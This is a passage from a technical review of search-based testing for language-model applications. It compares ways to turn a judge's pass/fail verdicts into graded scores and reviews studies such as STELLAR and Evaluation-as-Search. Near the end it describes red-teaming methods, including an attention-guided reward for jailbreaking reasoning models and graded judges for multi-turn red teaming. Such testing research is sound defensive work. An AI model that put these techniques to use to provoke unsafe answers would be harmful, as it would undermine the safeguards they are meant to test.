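| Split the verdict into criteria | A list of requirements | The share of requirements met | One judge call, or one per requirement | Every reply meets every requirement |
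| Read the judge's probabilities | Access to those probabilities | An average grade with decimals | One judge call | The judge is equally certain about every reply |
| Repeat the run | A system whose answers vary | An estimated failure rate | Many runs and verdicts | No run fails |
| Measure the distance to a failure | A known failure, and inputs that vary smoothly | A distance | A dozen or so runs for each direction tried | There is no failure to start from |

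### Asking for a grade

The simplest method is to ask the judge to grade the same request and reply instead of giving a pass/fail verdict. This costs no more than before, and Sorokin and colleagues scored unsafe answers this way.

A judge offered 101 grades may use only some of them, though, which leaves a search with fewer levels. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade several replies to each of 5,000 user requests from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different grades. When it graded two replies of similar quality to the same request, it gave them the same grade 66.5% of the time, while the reference scores for the same pairs tied only 16.1% of the time.

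The ties arise partly because judges tend to give high grades. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models grade pairs of replies in which one was known to be preferred. Some of the larger judges gave even the worse replies an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. On average, a judge gave both replies the same grade in 53% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, and in 36% on a scale from 1 to 10. A search that is trying to lower the grade hits a plateau when many replies get the top grade. Changing the judge can sometimes help. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges graded most solutions to research-level maths problems near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale.

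A judge can also give the same reply different grades. Girrbach and colleagues graded each reply ten times with some randomness in the judge's choice of words. The most consistent judges gave their most common grade in 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. A hill climber that compares single grades may therefore move because of noise. Always taking the judge's most likely grade removes this noise, but grades can still tie.

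Research on the best scale has not produced one answer:

- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judge models with 12 people on 150 items. Agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and lowest from 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between.
- *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that a 5-point scale made grades modestly more reliable, while a 7-point scale brought no consistent further gain.
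- In *PersistBench* (2026), three judges agreed on the exact grade for 40% of samples with five grades and 13% with ten. There were only 30 samples, and it is easier to agree by chance when there are fewer grades.
- Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tried five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale was the best one somewhere.

All four studies measure how well grades agree with people or with other grades. A search also needs grades that differ between similar requests, which high agreement doesn't guarantee, since two judges that give every reply a 5 agree perfectly. A tester can check for these differences before a search by taking a few dozen passing requests, making one small change to each, and counting how often the grade stays the same.

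Some of those ties will be correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) separates correct ties, where the answers are equally good, from ties that hide a real difference in quality. If an added "hm" doesn't change the assistant's reply, a finer scale can't help.

When tied replies do differ in quality, the judge can compare them directly. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, and ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where separate grades had tied but the reference scores had not, the direct comparison nearly always picked one reply, and 78.5% of those picks were right. Direct comparison looks well suited to genetic search, since a tournament only requires picking its best member, but Landesberg compared replies to the same request, and a search would have to compare replies to different ones. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 190 for twenty requests. In a stricter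 test that used four replies per request and accounted for the cost of the judge calls, comparing every pair did worse than grading each reply separately.

### Splitting the verdict into criteria

A tester can also replace one broad question with several narrow ones and add up the answers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of biomedical research questions, uses this formula:

score = total weight of the requirements met / total weight of all requirements

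For the car assistant, the requirements might be that the place exists, is Italian and has a rating of at least 4, and that the reply states the rating, offers to start the route and is polite. With equal weights, the curt reply about Trattoria Pizzeria meets four of the six requirements and scores 0.67. A friendly, complete reply about an invented restaurant fails only the first requirement and scores 0.83, so it looks safer than the curt reply even though inventing a restaurant is a serious failure. Giving the first requirement a weight of three corrects the order, with 0.75 for the curt reply and 0.63 for the one about the invented restaurant. Because the result depends so much on the weights, the original judge should still decide what counts as a failure.

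Narrow questions can make judges more consistent. When *OpenBioRQ* replaced grades on a few abstract qualities with a fixed checklist for each question, the rank correlation between different judge models rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The study left agreement with human experts to future work. A search generates new requests as it runs, so their checklists can't be written in advance. But the features used to build each request are known, so a program can fill in "Italian" and "at least 4".

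Six equally weighted requirements give seven possible scores, but each requirement is still a yes/no question, so the search gets no guidance until an answer changes. *Prosa* (2026) describes a method that splits coarse requirements into finer ones and removes those that overlap or conflict. This is like using smaller blocks in the eight-feature example, which greatly shortened the search. Unlike those blocks, the requirements may have little to do with the failure the tester is looking for; for example, breaking the politeness requirement doesn't necessarily bring the assistant any closer to inventing a restaurant.

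Each requirement can have its own grade. On criteria with ordered grades, the judge in *Autorubric* (2026) chose exactly the right grade only 38–58% of the time, but it was within one grade 85–93% of the time. An error of one grade matters more in a search than in a report, because neighbouring requests often differ by no more than one grade. *Autorubric* also points out that a single overall score can guide a search but doesn't show which requirement failed. With separate scores, a tester can search on one requirement at a time, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the conditions of a driving requirement.

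One call to the judge can cover the whole list of requirements, but some tools make a separate call for each one. With those tools, 1,000 tests with six requirements each take 6,000 calls.

### What a third grade adds

Even a three-grade scale captures information that pass/fail scoring leaves out. Cole's *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* works out how much, but it studies training rewards and does not test searches for failures.

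In Cole's model, each criterion has its own hidden score and cutoff. The hidden score is the answer's general quality, which counts more for some criteria than for others, plus random variation specific to that criterion. Both are normally distributed.

Suppose the cutoff is 0. One model's hidden scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, while another's have a mean and standard deviation of 2, so every score is twice as far from the cutoff. Now suppose the judge can also give a middle grade to scores between −1 and 0.

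| Hidden scores | Pass | Middle | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 84.1% | 9.2% | 6.7% |

If the middle grade counts as a failure, both models pass 84.1% of the time, but their results differ at the second cutoff. Cole proves that under these assumptions two fixed cutoffs determine both the mean and the standard deviation, so adding a fourth grade would reveal no further stretching of this kind.

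The experiments trained a small language model, with a larger one as its judge. On two problem sets, MATH and SciBench, the judge graded each answer on seven criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. Cole fitted the hidden-score model to 8,192 early answers from each set and then stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass/fail results, as the theory guarantees, but all of them changed the three-grade results. A statistical test would detect each of these changes from 1,024 answers at least 96.5% of the time. This detection rate is a best case, because the test is given both distributions in advance and the stretches are artificial.

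The model of hidden scores fitted MATH and SciBench only approximately, and it failed on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Its predictions of how the HealthBench grades would shift during training were worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that the medical tasks may be so varied that each criterion moves separately instead of following general quality.

If a model learns a style that raises its grade on every criterion in the same proportions as real quality would, no number of grades can distinguish it from a better model. Cole constructed two cases with identical grades whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points.

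Cole's argument for stopping at three grades is about the distribution of many answers, so it doesn't apply to a search, which compares individual requests. With three grades, all the clear passes still get the same score. The middle grade can help a great deal if it marks a halfway point on the way to failure. With eight features in two blocks of four, a score with only three values cut the longest search from 390,625 tests to 1,249. But the judge also has to use the middle grade. Cole's judge used it for about 17% of its ratings, and for only 7% on one criterion.

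In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), merging the middle of three grades into pass or fail produced a ranking of judges that was almost uncorrelated with the original. Part of that difference comes from the merging rule, which always counted a middle grade as correct and so most helped the judges that gave that grade most often. The paper's advice to keep three grades is still sensible.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

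A tester who can read the probability that a judge model gives to each grade can average the grades instead of taking the most likely one:

average grade = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5)

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Curt reply | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.3 |

The two replies no longer tie, and the judge has done no extra work. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves in general that taking the most likely grade can hide a difference that the average preserves. The average can also hide a difference, because a judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both give an average of 3.

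Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), using pairs of replies with a known preference. The average grade picked the preferred reply more accurately than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and data. A finer scale may not be enough, since GPT-4o's most likely grade tied on 17% of pairs with nine grades and on 20% with 99. On those tied pairs, the average grade was still over 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues similarly found that average grades matched human ratings better than most likely grades in most of their runs.

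Asking the judge to explain its grade before giving it can undo this benefit, because the explanation largely determines the grade. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, asking for an explanation first cut the spread of GPT-4o's grades by more than half. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the accuracy of the average grade was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. The effect may be stronger in newer models, many of which reason at length before they answer, but these experiments used older models.

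A tester can do the same with a plain yes/no verdict. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They describe the ordinary verdict as a one-bit version of this score, with many ties. Girrbach and colleagues found that P(yes) mostly sat close to 0 or 1 and matched reference ratings less well than average grades did. The clustering is less of a problem for a search that only ranks its inputs, because 0.9999 is still higher than 0.999. A search that uses the size of the difference between scores can take log P(yes) − log P(no), which turns these values into 9.2 and 6.9. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes this margin for each requirement on a list, converts it back to a probability and combines the results, so replies that all meet a requirement can still get different scores for it.

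Some services don't reveal these probabilities, and others reveal only some of them. According to *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most likely options at each position. The researchers gave any missing grade a probability of 0.00001. If the failing grades are missing for every reply, that part of the score is flat again because every reply gets the same value.

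A more basic limitation is that the probability measures how sure the judge is, which may have little to do with how close the reply came to failing. If the driver asks for a rating of at least 4, a competent judge is as sure about a 4.0 as about a 4.8, although the 4.0 barely passes. An oddly worded reply can also make the judge less sure without being any worse.

The judge's internal activity may contain information that its probabilities don't. Gulati and Wunder trained a small program to predict wrong answers to maths problems from this activity. When people could check only 5% of the answers, the program found more errors than P(yes) in all six comparisons, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. This method requires access to the judge's internal activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The program was less accurate on a different set of problems.

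### Running the system many times

The first three methods examine a single reply more closely. If the assistant's answers vary, a tester can instead send the same request many times and use the share of failures as the score. This works with any judge, but *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single run can only give 0% or 100%. Detecting small differences between requests takes a great many runs.

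Suppose one request fails 1% of the time and its neighbour 2%. A standard calculation gives the number of runs each request needs for a statistical test to tell them apart. The test uses a two-sided 5% level, meaning that it wrongly reports a difference between equal requests 5% of the time. It has 80% power, meaning that it detects the real difference 80% of the time. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The result of a single run has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so:

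*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)²

= 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,313

Each request therefore needs about 2,300 runs. At five seconds a run, comparing the two takes more than six hours and uses over four times the 1,000 tests that Sorokin and colleagues had for a whole search. A doubling is much easier to detect when the starting failure rate is higher.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs needed per request |
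|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |

A search doesn't need this much certainty at every step, because it can recover from some wrong moves. With 100 runs each, the request that fails 2% of the time shows more failures than its neighbour in about 61% of comparisons, the same number in 21% and fewer in 18%. This gives the search some guidance, but 200 runs is a lot for one comparison.

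Repetition also doesn't help find the first failure. Every request has an estimated failure rate of zero until some run fails, and by then the search has succeeded. Each pass is also slight evidence that a request rarely fails, so trying a new random request is usually better than rerunning an old one. Repetition is more useful for finding out which requests fail often, or for checking requests that are too important to test only once.

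Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show that five runs per prompt can be enough to estimate how often a model fails but not to identify the prompts that make it fail. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, and 4,923 of them never failed. In a separate round of 150 runs per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 failed at least once. The overall share of unsafe replies was nearly the same in both rounds, at 7.50% in the first and 7.54% in the second.

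They then used the first round to predict which prompts had hidden failures. The 10% of prompts that their model ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, about two and a half times as many as a random 10% would. Ranking prompts by their similarity in meaning to prompts that had already failed did nearly as well. This suggests that failures cluster in ordinary language as well as in programs that take numbers. The failure histograms in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) show a similar pattern for questions built from templates. Failures were spread fairly evenly over the names and places in the questions but concentrated on a few values of certain numbers.

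### Measuring the distance to a known failure

The last method gets a graded score from verdicts alone by measuring how far an input is from one with a different verdict. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. They wanted the smallest change to a picture that would change its label, and they assumed the classifier returned only the label. Small changes usually don't change the label, so the search starts on a plateau.

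Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, changed what the search tries to lower. They start from a picture *x*₀ with label *y*₀, choose a direction θ in which to change its pixels, and measure how far they must go before the label changes:

*g*(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which *f*(*x*₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ *y*₀

Here *f* is the classifier, λ is the distance, and dividing θ by its length ‖θ‖ means that only its direction matters. To find λ, the program first moves in equal steps until the label changes. It then tests the midpoint of the last step, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. Ten tests narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

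The label has only a few possible values, but *g*(θ) is a real number that usually changes gradually with the direction. The search can therefore try slightly different directions and move towards those with shorter distances. This takes many tests, because each value of *g* requires several. On a standard set of photographs, Cheng and colleagues used between about 71,000 and 237,000 tests, with more tests giving smaller changes. At five seconds a test, 71,000 tests would take about four days.

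Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of tests by estimating a good direction at the boundary, where the label changes. From a point *x* on the boundary, the program takes *B* small steps of length δ in random directions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. It records φ = 1 if the label is the new one and φ = −1 if it is the old one, and then averages:

direction = (1/*B*) × [φ(*x* + δ*u*₁)*u*₁ + … + φ(*x* + δ*u*_B)*u*_B]

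Suppose the program tries up, down, left and right, and only up and right give the new label. Subtracting down is the same as adding up, and subtracting left is the same as adding right, so the average points up and to the right, into the region with the new label. The program takes a step that way, then repeatedly halves the interval between the new point and the original picture until it is back at the boundary, usually closer to the original than before. The formula works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every φ is the same and the average of many random directions is close to zero.

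Both methods therefore need a starting point on the other side of the boundary. For a picture of a cat, any picture of a dog works, because the classifier already gives it a different label. That label is correct, so the dog picture isn't a failure, and the search turns it into one by moving it closer to the cat picture. With a pass/fail judge, everything on the other side of the boundary is a failure. The tester would have to find a failure before either method could start, so these methods can't shorten the search for the first one.

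The methods also need inputs that vary continuously. Blending two pictures pixel by pixel gives another picture, but there is no request halfway between "Italian" and "German". Some features of a request do have an order, such as the number of filler words. If a request passes with none and fails with six, repeated halving can find where the verdict changes in three tests. That point gives the request's distance from failure only if the verdict changes once, and requests in English may well pass, fail and pass again as words are added. Random variation in the answers can also produce a misleading verdict, and a single one sends the search into the wrong half. The speeds and distances in a driving simulator suit these methods much better, but testers of such systems usually have a margin already.

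## Experiments on language-model applications

Two studies from 2026 used a judge's grades to guide searches for failures in language-model applications. STELLAR tested chatbots and car assistants, and Evaluation-as-Search tested assistants that answer questions about meetings. Each found about two and a half times as many failures as simpler methods did. But both comparisons changed several things at once, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the grades.

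### How STELLAR builds a request

For the car assistant, STELLAR varies the style of the request (slang, politeness, how indirectly the driver asks) and its content (venue, cuisine, price, payment, parking, rating). It also varies small disturbances that imitate speech-recognition errors, such as missing words, fillers and soundalikes ("eye" for "I").

Sorokin and colleagues encode each feature as a number for the genetic search. If a feature's values have a natural order, they divide a value's position in the list, counting from zero, by the length of the list. For example, if the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 1/4 = 0.25. Venues have no natural order, so they get whole numbers, such as 0 for a hospital and 1 for a bar. Mutation usually moves a rating to a nearby value but can replace a hospital with any other venue. The encoding therefore helps determine which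 requests are neighbours in the fitness landscape.

A set of rules then removes combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. A language model writes a request of up to 12 words from what is left. Two experts checked 50 such requests and rated 93.5% of them valid on average, so a small share of tests don't express the features the search chose.

Each generation has 20 requests, and the first 20 are random. The search uses the usual selection, crossover and mutation, and also discards any request too similar to another. A run lasted two hours for the chatbots and three for the car assistants. Sorokin and colleagues ran each method six times on each system, for a total of more than 234,000 tests over 24 days.

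They compared STELLAR with three methods that ignore earlier results:

- **Random search** draws from the same features as STELLAR.
- **T-wise testing** uses the same features but chooses tests to cover combinations of any four of them.
- **ASTRAL**, an existing tool for testing chatbot safety, works systematically through combinations of its own, smaller set of features.

Random search gives the clearest comparison of these baselines, because a difference between STELLAR and ASTRAL could come from the features, the search, or both.

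### When a correct answer counts as a failure

For the chatbots, the judge's grade from 0 to 1 only guided the search, and a separate binary judge counted the failures afterwards. For the car assistants, the same two scores did both jobs. One of them rates the spoken reply:

reply score = 0.55*R* + 0.30*D* + 0.15*P*

*R* is relevance to the request, *D* is directness, and *P* is whether the reply offers a next step, such as directions. Sorokin and colleagues fitted the weights to overall verdicts from ten BMW participants and then checked the weights with BMW experts.

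The other score compares the place the assistant found with the place the driver asked for:

match score = sum of weight × (1 − distance) / total weight

The sum covers every constraint in the request. The kind of venue has a weight of 2, and every other constraint has a weight of 1. If the assistant returns several places, only the best one counts. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

The meaning of this threshold depends on how the judge's categories become numbers. The judge grades each of the three qualities 0, 1 or 2, according to the instructions in a follow-up by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. Since the final score runs from 0 to 1, these grades must count as 0, 0.5 and 1.

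| Reply | *R* | *D* | *P* | Reply score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, concise, offers a next step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | pass |
| Relevant, concise, no next step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | pass |
| Partly relevant, concise, offers a next step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.725 | fail |
| Relevant, somewhat wordy, no next step | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | fail |
| Relevant, very wordy, offers a next step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | fail |

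In the last row, the assistant finds the right restaurant and offers directions, but it takes too long to say so. That counts as one failure, the same as inventing a restaurant. The BMW participants also agreed least about directness. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, they reached 0.43 for directness, compared with 0.62 for relevance and 0.69 for the next step. Some of the failures STELLAR reports may therefore be matters of taste.

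The match score can also pass a wrong result. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and the assistant finds a Chinese one rated 4. The match score is (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75, which just passes. The reply score would probably still catch the mistake, because a reply that is only partly relevant can't score above 0.725.

With this formula, the reply score can take only four values before the search finds its first failure: 0.775, 0.85, 0.925 and 1. Only five of the 27 possible combinations of grades pass, and two of those give the same score. Four values guide the search better than the single value of a pass/fail score, but plateaus are still likely wherever the match score doesn't change either.

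### Grades and verdicts from the same judges

Before running the chatbot tests, Sorokin and colleagues checked eight judge models on 1,000 questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels. Each judge gave both a binary verdict and a grade. The F1 score in the table combines false alarms and missed failures, and a score of 1 is perfect. The ranking columns, from Sorokin and colleagues' follow-up, show how reliably a judge scores safe answers above unsafe ones, and a value of 0.5 is chance.

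| Judge | F1, binary | F1, graded | Ranking, binary | Ranking, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Grading made little difference to F1 for most judges, but it improved how seven of the eight ranked answers. Ranking matters more than F1 for a search, which uses scores mainly to order requests. The improvement suggests that the grades contain information missing from the verdicts. However, the test compares safe answers with unsafe ones. Before a search finds its first failure, it has to rank safe answers by how close they are to being unsafe, and the dataset's labels can't show whether the judges do that well.

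DeepSeek-V3 was the exception, with the best F1 score for binary verdicts (0.80) but an F1 score of only 0.40 for grades. The score for grades is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the runs must have differed widely. Most likely, grading worked normally in some runs and failed completely in others. A tester who chose this judge for its verdicts might have ended up with grades that were useless for guiding the search. Sorokin and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini, which did equally well at both tasks and was fast.

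### What STELLAR found

STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as the baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average. The improvements over every baseline were statistically significant. For the chatbots, the share of STELLAR's tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. For the car assistants, it ranged from 24% to 39%.

ASTRAL did better than both random search and T-wise testing on only two of the six chatbots, so spreading tests evenly over the features did not help much by itself.

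In one test of BMW's own assistant, the soundalike step turned "Show me please a bar" into "Schau me please a bar". The assistant treated this as German and replied in German that it had found nothing suitable. In another test, it told the driver to apply the filter "payment:card", an instruction meant for software. A BMW specialist with seven years' experience testing such systems considered all nine types of failure realistic, and two of them had not turned up in earlier testing.

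### Searching for mistakes about meetings

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in assistants that answer questions about a meeting from its transcript. Such an assistant may credit a proposal to the wrong person or report a tentative idea as a decision.

Their search generates new questions instead of mutating earlier ones. A language model called the planner chooses what kind of thinking the next questions should require, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. The planner is given earlier questions and scores but not the transcript. A second model reads the transcript and writes a question of the chosen kind, and a further check removes questions that are unnatural or unanswerable. The assistant then answers, and the judge grades the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness.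 The judge isn't shown the planner's reasons, because they might bias its grades.

An answer fails if the lower of its two grades is 3 or less. If the lower grade is 4, it is a near miss. A scoreboard, which Khairy and colleagues call a coverage map, uses both to give each kind of demand a priority:

priority = average reward + √(ln *N* / *k*)

Here *N* is the number of tests so far and *k* is the number that used this demand. A failure earns a reward of 1, a near miss 0.5 and any other pass 0. The second term favours demands that the search has rarely tried.

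Suppose the search has run 100 tests and tried two demands five times each, without a failure. The first demand produced five clean passes, so its priority is 0 + 0.96 = 0.96. The second produced four near misses and one clean pass, so its average reward is 4 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.4 and its priority is 1.36. With pass/fail rewards, both would have a priority of 0.96. The half credit therefore makes the planner rank the second demand higher before any test has failed.

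The system still uses pass/fail verdicts to label a demand "dead" after four tests without a failure. If tests of a demand fail 20% of the time, four in a row will all pass about 41% of the time, so this label can easily be wrong.

### Which parts of the search mattered

Khairy and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system. They ran each version three times on five transcripts, with up to 200 questions per run. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if that version were really as good as the full system.

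| Version | Answers that failed | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.1% | – |
| Random choice of demands | 2.9% | 0.006 |
| All questions written at the start | 4.5% | 0.001 |
| Faithfulness grade only | 5.2% | 0.004 |
| No scoreboard | 6.2% | 0.238 |
| One question at a time instead of ten | 6.5% | 0.379 |

The planner mattered most. Replacing it with random choices of demands cut the failure rate by more than half. The two versions found similar numbers of failures in the first round of ten questions, between 0.3 and 0.7, but the full system found more in later rounds. This suggests that the planner's advantage came from using earlier results, not from good initial guesses.

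Removing the scoreboard, which awards half credit for near misses, reduced performance by only 0.9 percentage points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The planner's record of earlier tests still included the grades, and a language model can respond to a run of 4s without a formula, so this result doesn't show that near misses don't matter. The experiment also removed the bonus for rarely tried demands, which is unrelated to grading.

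Another reason the version with only a faithfulness grade is hard to interpret is that it both gave the planner less information and changed what counted as a failure. An accurate answer that left out half the discussion now passed, so some of the drop from 7.1% to 5.2% would have happened even if the search had asked the same questions.

The full system was not the most efficient on every measure either. It used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per failure, about 2.1 million compared with 5.3 million for the random version. But a full run took 34.5 minutes, while a random run took 14.6. If both asked roughly the same number of questions, they found failures at nearly the same rate per minute. The version that wrote all its questions at the start took 6.1 minutes and found failures more than three times as fast, although they tended to be milder.

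### Failures shared between models

Khairy and colleagues also ran the full search on 20 transcripts with three assistants built on OpenAI models. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest model, gave failing answers 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. They then tested each question that had caused a failure on the other models.

| Model given the question | Failure first found on GPT-5.2-chat | Failure first found on GPT-4.1 | Failure first found on GPT-4.1-mini |
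|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | – | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | – | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54% | 53% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 62% |

The weaker OpenAI models failed about half of the questions that the strongest model failed, while the strongest model failed a much smaller share of the questions that the weaker ones failed. All five models failed 124 of the 1,047 questions.

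Even the low figures are encouraging for a tester facing a plateau. A question that failed on GPT-4.1 had a 20% chance of failing on GPT-5.2-chat, about four times the rate at which the full search found failures on that model. A tester may therefore find a first failure on a stronger model in fewer attempts by reusing old failures from a weaker one than by running a new search.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each gave acceptable answers to nearly half of the questions that the strongest model failed, so the results don't support Khairy and colleagues' description of these as subtle questions that no model handles. The table also doesn't include results from asking the same model a question again. Both the answers and the judge's grades may vary, so a failure that doesn't appear on another model might not have recurred on the original model either. Without repeat results, we can't tell how much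 of the difference between models is real.

### Grades from counted verdicts

A search can also get a graded fitness score by counting pass/fail results. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, looked for text edits, such as deleting characters or replacing words with synonyms, that make a language model change its answer. Each test is binary because the answer either changes or stays the same, but they tried each edit on many texts and used the share of answers that changed as the score. If 10 out of 30 answers changed, the score was 0.33.

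They then multiply this share by a similarity score, which measures how well the altered text keeps its meaning. In their example, a light change with a share of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. A heavy change that garbles the text has a share of 0.68 but a similarity of 0.11, so it scores 0.07. The search ranks the light change higher even though it alters fewer answers.

This works because the search is looking for a kind of change and can try it on as many texts as the budget allows. The score distinguishes a change that affects one text in 30 from one that affects ten, but if none of the candidates changes any answer, the landscape is flat again. Hyun and colleagues compared four genetic algorithms with random search on two models. MOEA/D, one of the genetic algorithms, reached the best scores but used the most computation. Because the study compared search methods, its results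 don't show what a different score would have done.

### What beating random search leaves open

The results for STELLAR have a similar limitation. Unlike STELLAR, random search has no score, but it also has no parents, crossover, mutation or survival of the best. A genetic search with a binary score would have all of these and could use them once it had found a failure.

Suppose two of the first 20 requests fail. If STELLAR picked parents at random, 10% of them would be failing requests. With a binary score, a tournament between two different requests selects a failing one whenever at least one of the two fails, which happens 19.5% of the time. A single round of selection therefore nearly doubles the share of failing parents, even without graded scores. If requests similar to a failing one also tend to fail, a search with binary scores could improve quickly from there. The published results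 don't show whether it would find two and a half times as many failures as random search.

To isolate the effect of grading, a tester has to run the same algorithm with a binary score and with a graded one, changing nothing else. Eddeland and colleagues did this for simulated cars and other machines. Neither Sorokin and colleagues nor Khairy and colleagues did it for language-model applications.

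Work on automated red teaming, where a program tries to provoke unsafe answers so that developers can fix the weakness, also uses graded signals. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They measured how much of a model's attention went to harmful words in the request and in its own reasoning. In 100 attempts, the 42 that worked tended to have less attention on harmful words in the request and more in the reasoning. A straight line can separate most successful attempts from failed ones on these two measures, and the red-teaming program's reward is the signed distance from that line. Two refused attempts can therefore earn different rewards. But a tester needs access to the model's internals and some successful attempts before drawing the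 line.

*Value Probes* (2026), a study of multi-turn red teaming, includes a judge that scores each conversation from 0 to 100. The judge's instructions define 0 as a firm refusal and give credit when the system's replies move towards the unwanted behaviour. These graded scores are meant to guide the search before it finds its first failure.

*SeekJudge* (2026) tested three rewards for training an agent that operates office software: a true/false reward, a continuous one, and a continuous one with extra scores for individual steps. The last worked best, with a test success rate of 38.8%, compared with 33.6% for the continuous reward alone. This suggests that scoring intermediate steps can help more than grading the final result alone. But the agent was learning to succeed at a task, and a search for failures has no equivalent list of steps to score.

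### How common the failures were

The plateau is most serious when failures are rare, but failures were common in these studies. In preliminary tests of the car assistant, three models failed more than 90% of the time, so Sorokin and colleagues excluded them. A search can't improve much on random testing when failures are that common.

Random search gives a better idea of the underlying failure rates than guided search, which concentrates on failures. The follow-up by Sorokin and colleagues reports random-search results for 18 combinations of system and model, with about 900 tests per run. The table shows the range across models for four of the five systems, along with the results for the original STELLAR search.

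| System under test | Failures per run, random search | Failures per run, STELLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (safety) | 21–198 | 91–412 |
| Navigation, open-source | 22–71 | 47–209 |
| Navigation, BMW | 103–148 | 152–245 |
| Car controls, open-source | 16–40 | 56–133 |

On the fifth system, BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, random search found between 32 and 281 failures per run. Guided search did significantly better than random search with only one of the three models.

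Across all 18 combinations, the failure rate under random search ranged from about 1.7% to 31%. At the lowest rate, a random search needs about 57 tests to find its first failure and has a 30% chance of finding one in the first 20 requests. At the middle of the range, about one test in 14 finds a failure. The meeting assistants were similar, with 2.9% of answers, or about one in 34, failing when the search chose its demands at random.

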